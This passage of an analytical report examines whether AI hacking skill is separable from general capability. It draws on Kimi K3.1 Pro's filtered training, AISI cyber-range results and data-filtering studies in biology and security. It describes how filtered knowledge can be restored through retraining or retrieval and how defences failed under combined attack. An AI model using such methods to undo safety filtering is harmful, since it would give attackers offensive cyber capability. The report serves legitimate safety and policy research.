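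The increase over Kimi K3 is much more certain, because a rise from 7 tasks to 17 is too large to attribute to chance. It happened even though Moonshot had removed the security material it identified, so most of K3.1 Pro's improvement at building exploits seems to have come from the rest of its training. This is among the strongest evidence for a large t, though Moonshot may have missed some security material, and the model kept whatever it had already learned about security as Kimi K3.

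General scores rose too, though by less. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%. The share of false claims in answers to deliberately difficult questions fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Coding improved by about 5 points and exploit building by nearly 48, which doesn't look like the result of a single underlying ability improving. But the exploit test counts only complete exploits, so its scores may rise more for the same improvement in ability.

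Kimi K3 may also have been unusually weak at hacking to begin with. CAISI scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may explain its poor performance. If those outputs included a lot of programming but little hacking, the model would learn general skills but not how to apply them to exploits. Further practice could then bring a rapid improvement that a more evenly trained model wouldn't get.

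Maier discusses Moonshot's cyber results in some detail but gives no general score for the version that kept the security material. If that version was also better at ordinary coding, Moonshot's cuts removed general skill along with cyber skill, and the difference between 90.5% and 81% overstates s. This could well have happened, because security tasks are demanding programming exercises. If the two versions were equally good at coding, the result would be a case of cyber skill falling alone, though a small and statistically uncertain one.

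### AISI's test of the released Kimi model

In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the released model's results on three cyber ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Faisal (2026) gives the counts in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Doing Life starts the model inside a small company network, while Doing Life Advanced starts it outside, with one vulnerable website as the way in. Zero Energy is the range without a planted route.

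| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Finished 3 of 10 runs, reached step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10 runs, reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none, reached step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro used the same agent software. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, and Kimi refused none of the tasks, so refusals don't distort the comparison. Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Removing security material therefore didn't leave Kimi further behind than open-weight models had been before.

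But AISI's result is better evidence of how capable the released model is than of what the removal did to it. AISI compared it with another company's model, not with the version that had kept the security material. According to Faisal, AISI also left out exploit building, the skill that Moonshot measured and in which Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5. Moonshot had no reason to remove the planning skill and persistence that ranges require. A removal that weakened only exploit building might barely change the results of these runs, and with 10 to 12 runs per range, AISI can't rule out modest differences.

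Kimi's hacking appears to lag behind its coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Kimi failed all 12 of its runs. If coding skill carried over fully to hacking, Kimi shouldn't be so far behind a model with a lower coding score.

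Moonshot's cuts are one possible cause, but the two comparisons aren't equally fair to both models. Maier notes that Moonshot ran Kimi at its highest reasoning setting and took its competitors' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' reports and its own runs. On Zero Energy, Kimi may not have had the extra access that a setup error gave GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra could also be the more capable model overall, which one coding benchmark wouldn't show.

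## Whether a distinct factor would give data filtering a target

A distinct cyber factor would not guarantee that data filtering works, and filtering could lower cyber scores even if cyber capability tracked general capability perfectly. Filtering has worked well on precise biological facts, which models learn from a small number of documents. Much of hacking is a skill that models also learn from ordinary programming material, so filtering out security material will probably weaken the skill without removing it. Even this partial effect may delay dangerous open-weight models by some months.

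The argument from a distinct factor to filtering has four premises:

1. Cyber scores contain a component that general capability doesn't explain.
2. Particular training material causes that component.
3. Developers can identify this material and remove it without also removing what programming and defence need.
4. Later training, searching at run time and general reasoning don't restore what the model lost.

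### The component and its cause

The evidence is mixed on whether hacking ability has a component that general capability doesn't explain. Claude Mythos Preview is probably better at hacking than its general capability would predict, but in Shanghai AI Lab's data, scores on one test of everyday agent work accounted for most of what scores on two hacking tests had in common.

The best evidence that training material could cause a distinct cyber factor comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed security text and reinforcement learning exercises on security from its training, and the model solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit-building tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept this material. Because Moonshot removed both kinds of material, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

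The reinforcement learning exercises may have mattered more than the training documents, because K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, according to Maier. If most of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 came from these exercises, removing documents would hardly affect that gain. Moonshot left out hacking exercises, but debugging exercises would still teach many of the same habits.

Refusals can also create a component, and filtering security text out of the training data wouldn't remove it. TechInformed reports that when AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with US models, they disabled the US models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5's safeguards allow it to look for flaws in source code but block it from generating exploits. In a test of the public version, the model would therefore look good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them,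 whatever its training had covered. Anthropic's own tests show the same pattern, and there the lack of cyber training is a plausible cause, but an outsider would need a version without safeguards to check.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If so, the weakness depends on which of a stronger model's outputs Moonshot copied, not on how many security documents it used.

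### What filtering achieved in biology

The best evidence that developers can remove dangerous material from training data without damaging a model's other capabilities comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Training used 550 billion tokens per model, and the last 50 billion included extra instructive and specialised material.

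To build the filter, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stronger version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of training documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weaker version differed only in the final phase, where it passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained to recognise hazardous content and removed only 4.96% of training documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

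O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as modifying viruses, which serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. In a harder version with 1,076 questions, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

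On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to drop. However, the models were small and were not trained as agents, and the questions test knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

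In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and no worse on other subjects.

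Filtering worked best when it removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. With this method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The finer method could suit security material, which often appears as a few lines in an otherwise ordinary bug report.

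In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered security text out of training data. Papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems made up 0.25% of the tokens in the full training set. Virology, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, each made up another 0.25%. They trained five filtered models, each with at most one of these four domains left in. On average, these models predicted ordinary text and code as well as the unfiltered model had after 99% of its training.

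Roland and colleagues then compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The filter removed every special domain except virology. The filtered models fell further behind on the removed domains as size increased, but stayed close on everything else. This is encouraging for filtering, but the result averages security with nuclear physics and Lisp, and the two largest sizes had only one run each. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could hack, and a model that is bad at predicting cryptography papers might still be good at finding a bug in a program.

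### Facts, skills and the needs of defenders

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked because the knowledge they targeted is precise and comes from a small share of training documents. By contrast, filtering out toxic text has had mixed results in other studies, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive.

Hacking requires some precise knowledge too, and models' scores on professional certification questions suggest that this part is separable. A filter could probably remove much of what a model knows about one company's firewall or an industrial control standard. The rest of hacking is harder to target, because a model that has never read about a certain kind of software flaw can still study a program's code, run it and work out why it crashes. By contrast, one WMDP-Bio question asks which mutations consistently appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through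 the air between mammals. A model can't deduce the answer or run the experiment itself, so it has to have read it.

Programmers do the same when they debug, and examples of debugging appear throughout ordinary code, manuals and forum discussions. A developer that removed them all would have a model that was much worse at programming. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of this trade-off, since strong coding skills are commercially valuable but also useful for cyberattacks.

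Attackers and defenders also need much of the same security knowledge. Someone who repairs a flaw usually wants an input that triggers it, to check that the repair works. CyberGym tests whether models can produce such an input and counts this towards offensive skill. Organisations that search their own software for weaknesses are also doing what an attacker does first. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, but the cuts to K3.1 Pro may have made it less useful for this.

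A filter might do less harm to defenders if it targeted only material on building exploits. This might work, since Opus 5 is good at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them. But defenders sometimes need exploits too, for example to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix at once. Anthropic therefore gives vetted organisations a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. A developer can't restrict access this way once it has published a model's weights.

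Even a well-chosen target can be hard to find in the data. Rathi and Radford point out that the word "virus" can belong to virology or computer security, depending on context. Small increases in the rate of labelling errors made their filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for poor labels but also made the models worse at everything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering large datasets is expensive, and harder when the text is in many languages.

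Roland and colleagues tested what happens when half the training data has no labels. The filter missed much of the material it was meant to remove, and the filtered models predicted the targeted domains as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. The researchers also tried an alternative to deletion that adds a small module to the network for each targeted domain and directs much of the learning from that domain into it. With the modules switched off, the models predicted those domains only as well as the unfiltered model had after 60% of its training, because the modules had also absorbed much of the unlabelled material.

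With this design, a developer could switch the security module off for the public and leave it on for vetted defenders, without training two models. It could also delete the module before releasing a model's weights. But if hacking depends mainly on skills stored in the rest of the network, the module would contain little of the hacking ability. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

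### Whether the model can recover what it lost

In biology, filtered models were slow to relearn the removed knowledge. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous material, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which retrains a finished model to suppress what it knows. Their unlearned model needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to recover as the model trained on data with medical words and phrases removed.

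O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting suitable training data, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. This obstacle is much smaller for hacking, because benchmarks such as CyberGym already provide real software flaws to train on, and a computer can check each attempt. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could therefore train it on them. Extra training of this kind barely improved OpenAI's gpt-oss, but security material had not been filtered from that model's training data, so it may have had less to gain. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether later training, such as reinforcement learning, would undo their separation.

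A model can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

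Rathi and Radford note that a person with such a search tool could find the passage without a language model, so the model adds little danger. This is less reassuring for hacking, because an agent can apply what it finds to hundreds of targets without a skilled person's help. They also warn that more capable models may need only a few examples to learn a dangerous skill, whether those examples slip through the filter or come from a search.

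The strongest objection is that a model can get much better at hacking through general improvement alone, as Opus 5 and K3.1 Pro seem to have done. Both models may be weaker at hacking than they would have been with security training, but their skill still rose without it.

### Why filtering could work without a distinct factor

Even if cyber scores closely track general scores across models, there may still be something separate for a data filter to remove. Factor analysis can only find ingredients that vary between models, so it would miss one that every model has in the same amount.

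A made-up example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that four developers all train on the same security text, and that their models' scores follow this formula:

cyber score = 0.5 × general score + 25

The 25 points come entirely from the security text.

| Model | General score | Cyber score, all keep the text | Cyber score, all remove it | Cyber score, only C removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
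| A | 40 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 35 | 60 |

When every developer keeps the text, general scores predict cyber scores perfectly, with a correlation of 1 and cyber residuals of zero, so a researcher would find no sign of a cyber factor. Yet removing the text lowers each model's cyber score by 25 points, or between 42% and 56%. The correlation stays at 1 if all four developers remove it, but falls to 0.26 if only C's developer does. Filtering then creates a cyber residual, because C scores 25 points below the trend of the other three models.

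Developers won't all use exactly the same amount of security text, but small differences would be easy to miss. If the text makes up 0.25% of the training data on average and its effect is proportional to its share, a model with 0.24% would lose one point and a model with 0.26% would gain one. Noise between test runs could easily be larger. Some overlap in training data is likely, because much of it comes from the public web. Rathi and Radford used the same collection of educational web pages as Roland and colleagues.

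A factor can also come from something other than the security text. Suppose all four models keep that text, but the developers of B and D add hacking practice worth 10 points. The practice would produce a factor, because B and D would beat their predictions on every cyber test. Removing the security text would still lower all four scores by 25 points and leave B's and D's advantage unchanged. A developer therefore could not use the size of the factor to estimate how much filtering could achieve.

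The existing scores are therefore compatible with security text contributing a lot to hacking ability or almost nothing. Only a comparison of two models that differ solely in the security text they were trained on could show which is true, but the two versions of K3.1 Pro also differ in their practice tasks.

### What a partial reduction is worth

If general capability keeps raising cyber skill, a filter that removes part of that skill mainly buys time. How much time depends on the share of a model's cyber time horizon that remains:

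delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / share remaining)

AISI estimates that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so a filter that halved it would delay a given level of skill by 4.7 months. Cutting the horizon to a quarter would cause a delay of 9.4 months, and cutting it to a tenth about 16. This assumes that filtered models improve as fast as unfiltered ones. The delay will be longer if filtering becomes more effective as models grow, as it did for Roland and colleagues, and shorter if better reasoning makes up for the missing text.

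K3.1 Pro's estimated loss of four to eight points on Epoch's scale would amount to a delay of three to seven months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The underlying difference may be only two tasks, so the real delay could be close to zero.

A few months would still matter for open-weight models. According to AISI, their lag behind the best closed models on cyber tasks had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026, from six to ten through most of 2025. During this lag, defenders can see what anyone will soon be able to download and run without safeguards, and they can use the closed models to find and repair flaws. They would benefit less if they depended on open models that the same filtering had weakened.

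The delay also depends on what other developers release. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish open weights that would extend the limit of cyber capability, InternetUA reports. It met that goal on Moonshot's own test, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The released Kimi model scored below that, and the version with the security material scored above it. But an attacker can use the DeepSeek model instead. Removing the security material lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points, but it lowered the best score available from these two open models by only 4.8 points, or about one task if the test had 21.

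Small reductions in a model's success rate at each step may matter more in long attacks, because their effects multiply. If filtering lowers a model's chance of success at each step of a 32-step attack from 98% to 95%, the model needs about five attempts for each success instead of two. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the average cost of a success would rise from about $320 to $870. The extra $550 would deter few serious attackers, but defenders would have about three more failed attempts to notice.
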